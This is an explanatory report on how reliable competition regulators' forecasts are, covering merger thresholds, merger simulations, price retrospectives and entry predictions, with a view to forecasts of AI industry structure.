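# How Reliable Are Regulators' Forecasts of AI Industry Structure?

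## What regulators predict and how a prediction is checked

Competition regulators are government bodies that enforce laws against monopoly, cartels and harmful mergers. Much of their work is forecasting. When two companies propose to merge, officials must estimate what prices, quality and competition would be like some years later with and without the deal. Since 2023, regulators have also made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Many are structural forecasts, meaning predictions about how many firms will compete in a market, how large each will be, or whether new ones can enter.

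Two agencies enforce competition law in the United States: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces consumer protection law, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Department of Justice's *Overview* of the current merger guidelines lists the statutes both agencies apply. A Supreme Court decision has since made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers that might weaken competition in Britain, and can prohibit or unwind them. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, reviews the largest deals that affect EU member states. It was due to finish rewriting its merger guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

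### Why the law requires forecasts

Separating two companies after they have combined their factories, staff and contracts is expensive, so US merger policy is "almost entirely prospective" (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2009, *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement*). The courts have long accepted this. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), cited in a PYMNTS column (2023), the Supreme Court described its task as trying "to predict the probable future consequences of this merger". A later ruling, quoted in a Mercatus Center paper, held that the merger statute "can deal only with probabilities, not with certainties".

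Officials also have to forecast quickly. Companies must report large mergers in advance and wait up to 30 days while the agencies do a first review. If doubts remain, the agencies issue a "second request", a detailed demand for documents and data, and have another 30 days once the companies have complied. Ashenfelter and colleagues counted an average of 71 such investigations a year over the preceding decade, across roughly 80 industries. The officials often started with little knowledge of the industry.

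In a typical case from August 2026, the FTC predicted that Henkel's proposed $725 million purchase of Liquid Nails, a rival to its Loctite construction adhesives, would lead to higher prices, lower quality and less innovation. After a seven-day trial, a federal court in New York agreed and permanently blocked the deal, according to Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel’s Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026). Nobody can check the forecast directly, because nobody will observe what the two brands would have charged under one owner.

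Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Mergers*, puts the number of US mergers at 15,000 to 25,000 a year, of which 10% to 15% are large enough that the companies must report them. In 2024 the FTC challenged 18 and the Justice Department 14. In *Shirley Temple Antitrust*, a speech he gave in May 2026 as acting head of the Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi said that the division had let through 99.5% of the mergers reported to it in fiscal 2025. He added that the division never approves a merger and only declines to block it. Still, each unchallenged merger implies a prediction that it will do no serious harm, or at least none that the agency could prove, so a track record that counts only the challenges leaves out nearly all the predictions.

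### Five kinds of prediction

The Henkel case depended mainly on a prediction about price after a merger. Price predictions are the easiest kind to check because prices are recorded. Economists can sometimes estimate the price in advance with a merger simulation, a model they fit to data from before the merger.

A prediction about entry concerns firms that are not yet in the market. Merging companies often argue that if they raised prices, new firms would enter and undercut them. The regulator has to judge whether any would, how soon, and on what scale. Checking the prediction takes time and has to cover when firms entered and how much they sold, because an entrant that takes six years to appear, or wins only 2% of sales, does little for customers.

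Regulators also predict whether a remedy will succeed. A remedy is a condition meant to preserve competition, such as selling a business to a rival. In January 2026 the Justice Department let Columbus McKinnon combine with Kito Crosby, another leading maker of hoists and lifting chains, provided that it sold its power chain hoist business to the investment firm Pacific Avenue Capital Partners. Assefi said that the buyer would use the assets to keep competing. This was a forecast about a market that did not yet exist, under an owner that had not yet run the business. Regulators are now making more such forecasts. *Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) counts settlements in at least 12 US merger investigations under the second Trump administration by July 2026. In the last two fiscal years of the Biden administration, the FTC reached four and the Justice Department none.

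Predictions about the direction of a technology concern which products will matter and which firms will become rivals. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) acknowledge that fast-changing markets make the future hard to predict, but do not treat this as a reason to hold back, because uncertainty does not by itself make harm less likely. The evidence has to meet the same standard as in any other case. Companies make technology forecasts too. According to Assefi, merging firms often tell the Antitrust Division that AI is replacing their industry, and he said he expected them to bring evidence.

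The last kind of prediction is whether today's dominant company will still lead in five or ten years. Assefi described two deals that US regulators allowed, Google's 2008 purchase of the advertising technology firm DoubleClick and Live Nation's 2010 merger with Ticketmaster, as failures that enabled the companies to exclude rivals in the following years. On his account both were misses, meaning that a harm happened that regulators did not predict. A false alarm is the reverse, a predicted harm that would not have happened. He made that judgment about the deals 18 years after Google bought DoubleClick.

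Predictions about entry and durability are themselves forecasts of industry structure. Price predictions usually depend on such a forecast, because the argument that prices will rise often starts from how few firms would be left.

### Markets, concentration and the structural presumption

To predict how few firms a market will have, a regulator first has to define the relevant market, the set of products and places it treats as competing with one another. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition* describes four ways to do this. Two rely on direct evidence, either that the merging firms compete substantially with each other or that a firm already has market power, the ability to profit from charging more than competition would allow. Officials can also look at practical signs, such as distinct customers, distinct prices or specialised vendors. The fourth way is the hypothetical monopolist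 test, in which officials consider whether a single firm that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices or otherwise worsen its terms. If too many customers would switch to something outside the proposed market, it is too narrow.

Once the market's boundary is set, the usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Merging firms with shares *a* and *b* always raises the HHI by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². If the two smallest firms merge, the index therefore rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

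US agencies use these numbers to presume that a merger is probably harmful when concentration, and the rise in it, pass set levels. The companies can rebut this structural presumption with evidence. The current levels come from the two agencies' 2023 guidelines. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* sets out two alternative tests, one based on the HHI after the merger and the other on the merged firm's market share, and both require the HHI to rise by more than 100 points. The 2010 guidelines set higher levels, an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

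| | Worked example | 2010 guidelines | 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI after the merger | 3,400 | above 2,500 | above 1,800 |
| Rise in HHI | 400 | above 200 | above 100 |
| Merged firm's share | 30% | no such test | above 30%, with a rise above 100 |

The example meets the HHI test under either version. Its 30% share falls short of the share test, which requires more than 30%, but meeting one test is enough. The two versions differ on smaller deals. If a firm with 20% buys one with 5%, the HHI rises by 200 points, which in a highly concentrated market triggers the presumption now but would not have under the 2010 rule. A market of five equal firms, with an HHI of 2,000, now counts as highly concentrated.

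The Biden administration's 2023 merger guidelines have outlasted it, despite some doubt that they would. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), a memo to staff, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that they "are in effect", and the Department of Justice said that it would use them "until further notice". In January 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quoted an FTC lawyer who called them helpful for AI mergers because the field is so volatile. They were still in effect as of June 2026, according to the trade group ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). They bind only American officials, and the CMA applies no numerical threshold.

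*The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines* (Wohlleben and Bernardini, 2025) tests how well the presumption predicts price increases. The two economic consultants simulated 30,000 markets of four to nine firms, merged two firms in each, allowed for small cost savings, and compared the resulting price changes with the mergers that each set of thresholds would flag. The 2010 thresholds flagged 14.5% of the mergers that lowered prices and missed 2.7% of those that raised prices by 2% or more. The 2023 thresholds missed only 0.03% but flagged 53.1% of the price-lowering mergers. A simpler rule, which flags any rise in HHI above 200 regardless of the HHI's level, did better than the 2023 thresholds on both measures. It flagged 32.8% of the price-lowering mergers and missed none of those that raised prices by 2% or more. These figures come from simulated mergers, and a flag leads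 to closer scrutiny, not an automatic ban. The results do suggest that the rise in HHI is more informative than its level.

These calculations depend on where the regulator draws the market's boundary. If the regulator in the worked example drew the market twice as large, the merging firms' shares would halve to 10% and 5%. The rise would then be 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, which is not above 100, so neither test would apply. Doubling the market cuts the measured rise to a quarter, so lawyers fight hard over market definition.

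### How a retrospective works

A merger retrospective is a study of what happened to prices or other outcomes after a merger was complete. Simply comparing prices before and after can mislead, because other things that affect prices may also have changed. Ashenfelter and colleagues imagine two Midwestern gasoline refiners that merged on 1 January 2008. Gasoline cost about $3.03 a gallon the week before, $4.03 six months later and $1.57 at the end of the year. Over the same period, crude oil rose from $96 a barrel to $140 and then fell to $39. An analyst who ignored crude oil would wrongly attribute the rise in gasoline prices to the merged firm's market power and the fall to its greater efficiency.

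The usual cure is a control group, meaning similar products that face the same costs and demand but that the merger did not touch. Write the price of the affected product at time *t* as

$$p_{M,t} = a_M + g_t + b \cdot \text{Post}_t$$

where $a_M$ is its normal price level, $g_t$ stands for everything that moves prices in the whole industry (crude oil, say), $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the merger and 0 before it, and $b$ is the merger's effect. The control product has its own normal level and the same industry-wide movements, but no merger:

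$$p_{C,t} = a_C + g_t$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels $g_t$ and, leaving out random error, gives a constant gap between the two products plus $b$. The amount the gap widens after the merger is therefore the estimate of the merger's effect. If the merging brands go from $10.00 to $11.20 while the control goes from $10.00 to $10.80, the merger raised prices by 40 cents, or 4%, and the other 80 cents of the increase would have happened without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

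The comparison is valid only if $g_t$ is the same for both products. In the summer of 2000, refinery problems in the Midwest raised gasoline prices there by nearly 60 cents in little over a month, while prices in distant regions changed much less. A study that used one of those regions as its control would have wrongly attributed the spike to any Midwestern merger that season. A control can also be too close to the merging brands. If it competes with them, its own price may rise in response to theirs, and the estimated effect will be too small.

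The FTC uses retrospectives to learn whether it has been letting harmful mergers through and to test the tools it uses to make predictions. Its economists had published 30 of them by about 2020, starting with a 1984 study of the microfilm industry. The hospital studies seem to have changed policy. The agency obtained 13 federal injunctions in hospital cases from 2008 to 2018, compared with two in the previous 11 years, though it admits it cannot measure how much of the change came from the studies.

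Most retrospectives look at mergers between direct competitors and at prices over a short period. Effects on innovation, which take longer to appear, get much less attention. Retrospectives can only examine mergers that went through, and Ashenfelter and colleagues add that researchers have mostly picked deals close to the line between challenge and clearance. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), by the law firm Covington, raises the possibility that the agencies' attitude deters some companies from proposing deals at all. Researchers can therefore find harms that regulators missed among the mergers they cleared, but if regulators wrongly blocked a merger, as they may have done with Henkel, there are no post-merger prices to study.

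### Wrong predictions and wrong decisions

A decision can be right even if the forecast behind it turns out wrong. After an in-depth investigation, the CMA decides on the balance of probabilities, so it asks whether harm is more likely than not. Suppose it clears ten mergers and judges each 30% likely to harm competition. If its judgement is sound, about three of the ten will do so, and critics will be able to cite them as failures, but all ten clearances were correct under the legal standard. If seven harmed competition, the 30% estimate would look wrong. It takes a run of cases to tell whether such estimates are sound. Scoring rules test this by grading stated probabilities against outcomes.

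An accurate forecast gets the size of a change right as well as its direction. If a regulator blocks a deal because it expects prices to rise by 8%, when they would have risen by 4%, its forecast was poor, but it would probably have made the same decision with a good one.

The two errors also have different consequences. Wohlleben and Bernardini point out that an agency that raises a false alarm at the screening stage can still clear the merger after a closer look. But it may be unable to challenge a merger it has already cleared. The CMA cites reviews that warned of too little enforcement in digital markets. One found that the five largest digital firms had made over 400 acquisitions in the ten years to 2018 and that none had been blocked. An official who takes that warning seriously may reasonably oppose some deals that are probably harmless, if the law allows it.

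### The layers of the AI industry

Regulators now apply these methods to the AI industry, which has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the leading designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Cloud computing companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train general-purpose models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work at or near the highest current capability, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are the products that reach users. Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs its own chips, runs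 a cloud, trains its own models and sells applications, so a company may buy computing power from Google while competing with it for users. That raises the possibility of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input or a route to customers that they need. Each layer needs at least one relevant market of its own, because an HHI for cloud computing does not show how many firms sell chatbots.

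## Checking price predictions against what mergers did

Price predictions have the longest record of any that regulators make. Regulators forecasting a price usually have years of sales data, a settled body of theory and an outcome that economists can measure within two years, none of which they have when forecasting who will lead an industry in ten years. If price forecasts often miss, forecasts of industry structure probably deserve even less confidence.

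### From sales data to a predicted price

The most explicit price predictions come from merger simulation. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. The economist first estimates demand, meaning how many customers each product loses when its price rises and where those customers go. Outsiders rarely see a firm's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, so the economist infers it by assuming Bertrand competition, in which every firm already charges the price that maximises its own profit given its rivals' prices. The observed price and the estimated demand then imply a profit margin, and subtracting that margin from the price gives the marginal cost. Finally, the economist changes the ownership so that two products that used to compete belong to one company, and solves for the new prices at which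 no firm could gain by changing its own.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Two brands each cost $10 and each sell 40 units a week. Estimated demand for the first brand is

$$q_1 = 115 - 10\,p_1 + 2.5\,p_2$$

and demand for the second is its mirror image. If the first brand raises its price by $1, it loses 10 units, and 2.5 of them go to the second brand. That 25% is the diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost customers who switch to one particular rival.

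While the brands have separate owners, the most profitable price for the first brand satisfies $q_1 = 10\,(p_1 - c)$, where $c$ is its marginal cost. With sales of 40 and a price of $10, the margin must be $4, so the cost is $6. After the merger, a quarter of the customers whom the first brand drives away still earn the company a margin, at the second brand. The condition becomes

$$q_1 = 10\,\big[(p_1 - 6) - 0.25\,(p_2 - 6)\big]$$

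The brands are alike, so they will have the same price *p*, and both equations become 115 − 7.5*p* = 7.5(*p* − 6). Solving gives *p* = $10.67, so the simulation predicts a price rise of 6.7%.

The predicted price depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. The example uses a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1% price rise always reduces a brand's sales by 2.5%, at any price. With the same starting prices, sales, costs and diversion ratio, the predicted price is now $12.86, a rise of 29%. Data from before a merger often cover a narrow range of prices, over which the two curves look much alike, so the data may not be enough to tell which prediction is better.

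If the merger lowered production costs, the price would rise by less, but in this example marginal cost would have to fall by 22%, from $6 to $4.67, to keep the price at $10. The standard method also assumes that firms compete in the same way before and after the merger, so it leaves out the possibility that firms can more easily keep prices up together when there are fewer of them.

In *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004) proposed a rule for merger simulations based on the test US courts use to screen expert testimony. Every modelling choice likely to matter should come with either a justification or a calculation of how much the result changes without it. The rule is also useful to readers, because a regulator that publishes a single simulated price rise without a range has left out much of what they need to judge it.

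### The pricing-pressure shortcut

Officials often have neither the time nor the data for a full simulation during a first review. A simpler formula uses only the diversion ratio and the profit margin. When the two products have the same price,

$$\text{pricing pressure} = \text{diversion ratio} \times \text{margin}$$

With 25% diversion and a 40% margin, the pressure is 10%. In the example above, one in four customers who leave the first brand switch to the second, where the company earns $4 from each. The company therefore gets back an average of $1 per customer who leaves. This gives it the same incentive to raise the first brand's price as a $1 increase in that brand's costs, which is 10% of its price.

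Companies usually pass on only part of a cost increase to customers. If they pass on half, the predicted price rise is 5%. Half is correct when the demand curve is a straight line, but other curves give other figures, sometimes much larger. The shortcut's 5% is lower than the full simulation's 6.7% because the shortcut holds the second brand's price at $10. In the simulation both prices rise, and each increase makes the other more profitable.

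The shortcut leaves out any new competitors, and it leaves out cost savings unless the official subtracts them. If the merger cut marginal cost by 5%, or 30 cents, the net pressure would fall from $1 to 70 cents and the predicted price rise from 5% to 3.5%.

Full simulation may need less data than economists used to think. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024), by an FTC economist, proves that under certain assumptions about consumers, an analyst can predict percentage price changes without seeing prices. The analyst still needs to know how much consumers spend on each product, what margins the merging firms earn and how consumers' tastes vary. This method would help where prices are hard to observe, but it replaces price data with an assumption that all consumers respond to price in the same way.

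### How simulated prices compared with real ones

In an early test, Craig Peters simulated five airline mergers of the 1980s and compared the results with actual fare changes on routes that both merging airlines had flown. According to Werden and colleagues, the simulations under-predicted the actual price effects. Chiang and colleagues conclude from his work that different assumptions about how airlines compete might have given more reliable results.

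Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, tested simulations of two consumer-goods mergers, one in motor oil and one in breakfast syrup. They fitted several demand models to data from before each merger, simulated the new prices, and then estimated the actual price effects using data from before and after. Motor oil prices rose moderately and syrup prices hardly changed. Some simulations came close, but overall they predicted too small a rise for motor oil and too large a rise for syrup. Cost changes do not seem to explain the errors, because marginal costs would have had to change by more than 15%, which is implausible for products made so simply.

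Simulation did better on a merger in the Swedish painkiller market, after which the merging firms raised their prices by about 40% (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016). It correctly predicted a very large increase by those firms but underestimated the change in rivals' prices. Large effects should be the easiest to get right, since an error of five percentage points hardly matters when prices rise by 40%, but most disputed mergers involve much smaller price changes.

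Chiang and colleagues compared two kinds of simulation on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, using a 10% sample of US airline tickets. Where the merger cut the number of airlines flying between two cities from three to two, fares rose by 2.92% relative to routes it did not affect. The standard simulation predicted an average rise of 6.66%. Its median prediction was only 1.45%, but a few very large predictions, of up to 40%, raised the average. These were for routes where American and US Airways carried nearly all the passengers and the third airline was tiny, so the simulated merger came close to creating a monopoly.

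Their alternative drops the assumption of Bertrand competition. A neural network learns from pre-merger data how fares vary with market shares and costs, while the model still requires supply and demand to balance. This method predicted an average fare increase of 2.16%, with a median of 2.05%. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual fares, was 67, compared with 366 for the standard method.

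That is a big improvement, but it comes from a single merger whose outcome the economists already knew, and they call the exercise illustrative. They also left out how airlines adjust fares over time and choose their route networks. Airlines suit this approach unusually well because they fly many separate routes with different numbers of competitors, and the model can learn from the differences. Chiang and colleagues warn that older methods may work better when a merger would create a market structure radically unlike any in the historical data. A merger between two frontier AI developers would probably be such a case, since there are few developers and no large set of separate markets to compare.

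*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), the broadest and most recent test, compared simulated with actual price changes for 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods, the food, drink and household products that supermarkets sell. The simulated changes were typically larger than the real ones, but full simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than either the structural presumptions or approximations of the merger's effect.

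These two results are compatible, because a method that doubled every price change would still rank the mergers correctly. Simulated price rises are therefore more useful for comparing deals, such as judging one with a simulated rise of 8% more worrying than one with 3%, than for forecasting how much prices will go up. Scaling every simulated figure down would not correct the forecasts, because simulation predicted too little for the 1980s airline mergers and for motor oil.

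### What the published retrospectives found

Regulators also rely on the more general prediction that mergers in markets with few firms tend to raise prices. In *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?* (2014), Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg collected 49 studies covering 21 industries. Bork was a legal scholar whose 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* helped loosen US merger policy. He thought a merger was unlikely to harm consumers unless it created a monopoly or a dominant firm, and he would have allowed most deals that left three significant companies.

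Of the 49 studies, 36 found price increases. The results varied by industry.

| Industry | Studies | Found price increases |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 8 | 8 |
| Banking | 7 | 6 |
| Hospitals | 7 | 5 |
| Petroleum | 9 | 4 |
| Other industries | 18 | 13 |

Thirteen studies found price reductions and 13 found no meaningful change. The counts add up to more than 49 because some studies looked at several mergers. Many of the price increases came in markets that still had at least three major firms, which contradicts Bork's rule. But the evidence does not support a rule that concentration always raises prices. In one study of five consumer-goods mergers, prices rose in four markets but not in pancake syrup, where concentration had increased the most.

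Even the size of a past price change can be uncertain. Four studies estimated that the 1986 merger between Northwest Airlines and Republic Airlines changed fares by 9.5%, 7.2%, 5.6% and −1.8%. Since the studies disagree even on whether fares rose or fell, a forecast that missed by three percentage points may have been no worse than the measurement used to check it. Because of such disagreement, Ashenfelter and colleagues declined to calculate a typical price effect across studies.

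### The dispute over Kwoka's averages

*Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, by the Northeastern University economist John Kwoka, combined published estimates for 42 mergers, along with a few joint ventures and other agreements. It found that prices rose by about 7.2% on average after the mergers. Kwoka concluded that US agencies let too many harmful mergers through and had become more lenient since the 1980s. He also judged that their remedies did little good. Prices rose by an average of 7.05% where the agencies had required companies to sell assets, and by 16.03% where they had imposed conditions on how companies behaved.

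Michael Vita of the FTC and his co-author Osinski criticized the sample and the statistics. Some of the mergers dated from the 1970s, and other bodies, such as the Transportation Department, had decided several of them, so they were weak evidence of how the FTC and the Justice Department behave now. Almost a quarter of the 42 were mergers of academic journals. The results on remedies came from only ten cases, six with asset sales and four with conduct conditions, and Kwoka later conceded that three of the ten should not have been included.

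The statistical complaint was that Kwoka gave every estimate equal weight and reported no standard errors, which measure how far an estimate could be off by chance. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error. Suppose one study finds a 10% price rise with a standard error of 5 points, and another finds 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 6%. The weights are 1/25 and 1, so the weighted average is

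$$\frac{0.04 \times 10 + 1 \times 2}{0.04 + 1} \approx 2.3\%$$

because the second study is far more precise.

Kwoka replied that this weighting was not feasible in economics, where one study often reports several estimates of the same effect. He also said the critics had ignored other chapters of his book, including one on studies of whole groups of mergers. He accepted that one merger, Xidex's purchase of Kalvar, should not have been in the sample. Removing it cut the average price rise after asset sales from 7.0% to 5.6%, which he said was still well above zero.

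Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, replied that economics journals had published many studies with exactly this weighting and that Kwoka's preferred textbook recommended it. He quoted Kwoka's remark that the group studies could not be matched to what agencies had done. He argued that, without standard errors, neither 7.0% nor 5.6% could be distinguished from noise. He also disputed the claim that the agencies had grown more lenient, because Kwoka had left out the mergers that agencies cleared without a public explanation. When Vita and Osinski added those mergers, they found that the agencies had cleared half of the transactions in both the 1980s and the 2000s.

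Vita's statistical argument is stronger, because seven remedy cases of uneven quality cannot show that remedies generally fail. But Vita was defending the record of the agency he worked for, and a flaw in the evidence that enforcement was too weak does not show that it was strong enough. Kwoka kept his position, and in *Reviving Merger Control* (2018) he called for ten reforms, including stricter use of the guidelines' thresholds and a stronger structural presumption. By then he also cited rising concentration, falling entry and persistent profits across the economy, and Vita's criticisms of the merger sample do not apply to that evidence.

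### Studying every large merger in a sector

Both Kwoka and his critics used mergers that researchers had chosen to study, often because the deal was in the news or the data were easy to get. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) avoids that problem by including every US deal worth more than $280 million between 2006 and 2017 in which both companies sold competing consumer packaged goods. The latest version covers 47 deals, or 129 mergers when each product market is counted separately.

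For each merger, they estimated each brand's price trend over the 36 months before, adjusting for the season, ingredient costs and household income. They extended that trend over the 24 months after the merger and treated the gap between predicted and actual prices as the merger's effect. They did not use a separate control group because rivals might react to a merger and the other usual controls had practical drawbacks. Comparable products in other markets are hard to find for 129 cases, and using cities where the merging firms sold little would have ruled out 39 national mergers.

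The weakness of this method is that anything else that moved prices at the same time counts as an effect of the merger. To test for this, the economists repeated the exercise with random dates in place of the real merger dates. The effects estimated from random dates centred on zero and varied less than those estimated from the real dates. Mergers therefore seem to change prices, although some of the measured variation is noise.

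Prices rose by 0.3% on average, and the median change was zero. A quarter of the mergers lowered prices by more than 2.1%, and another quarter raised them by more than 3.7%. Depending on the method of calculation, the average ranged from −0.6% to 1.0%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the effects varied, from 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Because the effects varied so much relative to the average, the average is of very little use for predicting the effect of any particular merger.

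Prices stayed flat, but the merging firms sold 6.4% less on average, and their products appeared in 2.7% fewer stores. A forecast of price alone can be correct and still miss a loss to customers.

The economists also checked whether the concentration measures that regulators use to screen mergers predicted price changes. Each extra 100 points that a merger added to the HHI was associated with a price rise about 0.2 percentage points larger for the merging firms and 0.3 points larger for their rivals. The level of the HHI had no consistent relationship with price changes, as in Wohlleben and Bernardini's simulated markets. The merging firms' combined market share was somewhat useful as a predictor. But no combination of these measures with market size and the share of store brands explained as much as 10% of the variation in price changes.

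Concentration screens predict price effects better at the extremes. When the HHI rose by more than about 175 points, or the merging firms together held more than about 20% of the market, the economists could say with 90% confidence that the merging firms were more likely than not to raise prices.

### What an investigation adds

Bhattacharya and colleagues then built a model of how the agencies decide. In the model, officials start with an expectation based on the market's structure, learn more from their investigation, and act if they then expect prices to rise by more than some threshold. The economists fitted the model to the actual decisions and price changes. They estimated that the agencies behave as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than 4.8% to 6.3%.

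The model also estimates how accurate the agencies' forecasts are. Officials would correctly predict whether prices will rise or fall 56% of the time from market structure alone, and 83% of the time after an investigation. This suggests that a regulator's prediction after months of studying internal documents and customer data deserves much more weight than one based on market shares.

The economists inferred the 83% from a model in which forecast errors follow a bell curve, rather than by scoring written predictions. They had only ten challenged mergers to work with, four of which the companies abandoned, and the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The agencies' forecasts looked less precise when the economists used purchases recorded by a sample of households instead of store sales, with a correlation between forecast and outcome of 0.66 rather than 0.85.

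Predicting the direction of a price change is easier than making the right decision about a merger, which depends on whether the price rise will exceed the threshold. The agencies made the right decision 45% of the time without an investigation and 59% with one. In the model, about half of the mergers they allowed raised prices, and they rarely blocked one that would have lowered prices. This gives some support to Kwoka's view that many harmful deals get through, although many of the increases were small. Challenging every merger with an expected price rise above 2.5% would have quadrupled the agencies' caseload.

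### How the headline figures moved between drafts

The average effect in this study was not always close to zero. Its first two public drafts reported that mergers raised prices by 1.5%.

| Version | Mergers | Average price effect | Middle half of mergers | Estimated threshold for a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, April 2023 | 126, in 50 deals | 1.5% | −2.3% to 5.3% | 8–9% |
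| Bhattacharya and colleagues, December 2023 | 130, in 50 deals | 1.5% | −2.3% to 5.3% | 8–9% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, August 2025 | 129, in 47 deals | 0.3% | −2.1% to 3.7% | 4.8–6.3% |

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the US organisation that circulated the drafts, publicised the earlier numbers in a summary, *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published the study in 2026. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought that mergers in this sector raised prices more than they seem to have.

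The 2025 version uses 36 months of data before each merger, up from 24 in earlier versions, and adjusts prices for inflation. It also includes ingredient costs and household income in the main calculation, while the first draft used them as an additional check. These are all reasonable improvements, and any of them could shift an average by a point.

The 0.3% average has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so the change from 1.5% to 0.3% is about three times the standard error. A standard error accounts for chance in the data but not for the choice of method. The true uncertainty in any single retrospective is therefore probably wider than reported, and policy arguments that depend on an average of one or two per cent deserve particular caution. The spread of price changes was more stable. In every version, some mergers clearly raised prices and others lowered them, and officials could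 learn little from the average about which mergers would raise prices.

### Mergers that nobody can observe

Retrospectives miss mergers that regulators block, that companies never propose, or that no researcher chooses to study. Studying every large deal in a sector adds only the third group.

Leaving out blocked mergers can make accurate regulators look overcautious. Suppose companies propose ten mergers in concentrated markets. Five would raise prices by 10% and five would leave them unchanged, so the average increase would be 5%. If regulators block four of the harmful ones, researchers can study only the remaining six, whose average increase is 1.7%. They may conclude that concentration is a poor warning sign and that regulators worried too much, when the average is low because regulators blocked most of the harmful mergers.

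Bhattacharya and colleagues tried to correct for this with their model of the agencies' decisions. Among completed mergers, each additional 100-point rise in HHI was associated with a price increase about 0.2 percentage points larger for the merging firms. After allowing for the mergers that the agencies stopped or changed, the figure was about 0.5 points. Concentration therefore predicts price rises better than completed mergers alone would suggest. The correction depends on the same ten challenged mergers and does not account for deals that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge.

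The same problem affects tests of merger simulation. Officials are unlikely to clear a merger with a large simulated price rise unless something else reassures them, such as good evidence of cost savings. Completed mergers with high simulated price rises are therefore the ones where the simulation was most likely to be too high. This may explain part of the over-prediction that Bhattacharya and colleagues found across 101 mergers, and simulations of the deals regulators blocked may have been more accurate.

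One way to learn about blocked mergers is to study those that were only narrowly allowed. *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices* (Ashenfelter and Hosken, 2008) examines five completed consumer-goods mergers, chosen because they seemed, from the public record, to have troubled the agencies most. Four of the five led to some price increases. Ashenfelter and Hosken treated the results as an upper bound on the likely effect of completed mergers, since less worrying deals should have done less harm.

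Results like these also help show whether the agencies are too lenient, which the average effect of all mergers cannot settle. The worst merger they allowed doesn't necessarily show how much harm they were willing to accept, because they may have misjudged its effects. Mergers they came close to blocking are more informative. If prices usually rise after those, the agencies should probably have blocked more of them. Kwoka suggested that published studies include a disproportionate number of these mergers, because agency scrutiny attracts press attention. If so, his 7.2% figure describes borderline mergers better than mergers in general, and it is not far from the 4.8% to 6.3% at which the agencies seem to act.

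Retrospectives cover short periods partly because, as Ashenfelter and colleagues point out, a control product whose price tracked the merging brands' prices for a few years cannot credibly be expected to do so for 5, 10 or 15 years. The products' costs and demand diverge over time. The record therefore supports moderate confidence in a regulator's forecast of whether prices will rise or fall over about two years, when that forecast is based on a full investigation.

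## Checking predictions that new competitors would appear

Regulators sometimes clear a merger because they expect new rivals to replace the competition it removes. These decisions require predicting who will compete in the market, so they are the closest precedents for forecasts of AI industry structure. The most useful evidence comes from a review of eight British mergers and from a long attempt to turn Dish, an American satellite television company, into a national mobile network.

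### The test for new entry

The CMA accepts new entry, or the expansion of small firms already in the market, as a reason to clear a merger only if it would be timely, likely and sufficient. Timely usually means within two years, though the CMA varies the period from case to case. Sufficient means large enough to replace the competition that the merger would remove.

A prediction of entry can fail in several ways. Suppose an official thinks a rival has an 80% chance of entering, an 80% chance of arriving in time if it enters, and an 80% chance of growing large enough if it arrives in time. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

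Some clearances depend on a looser claim, that entry would be so easy that the merged firm would not risk raising prices. This is harder to check because, if nobody enters, the threat of entry may have worked or entry may have been harder than the regulator thought. Prices can help distinguish between these explanations.

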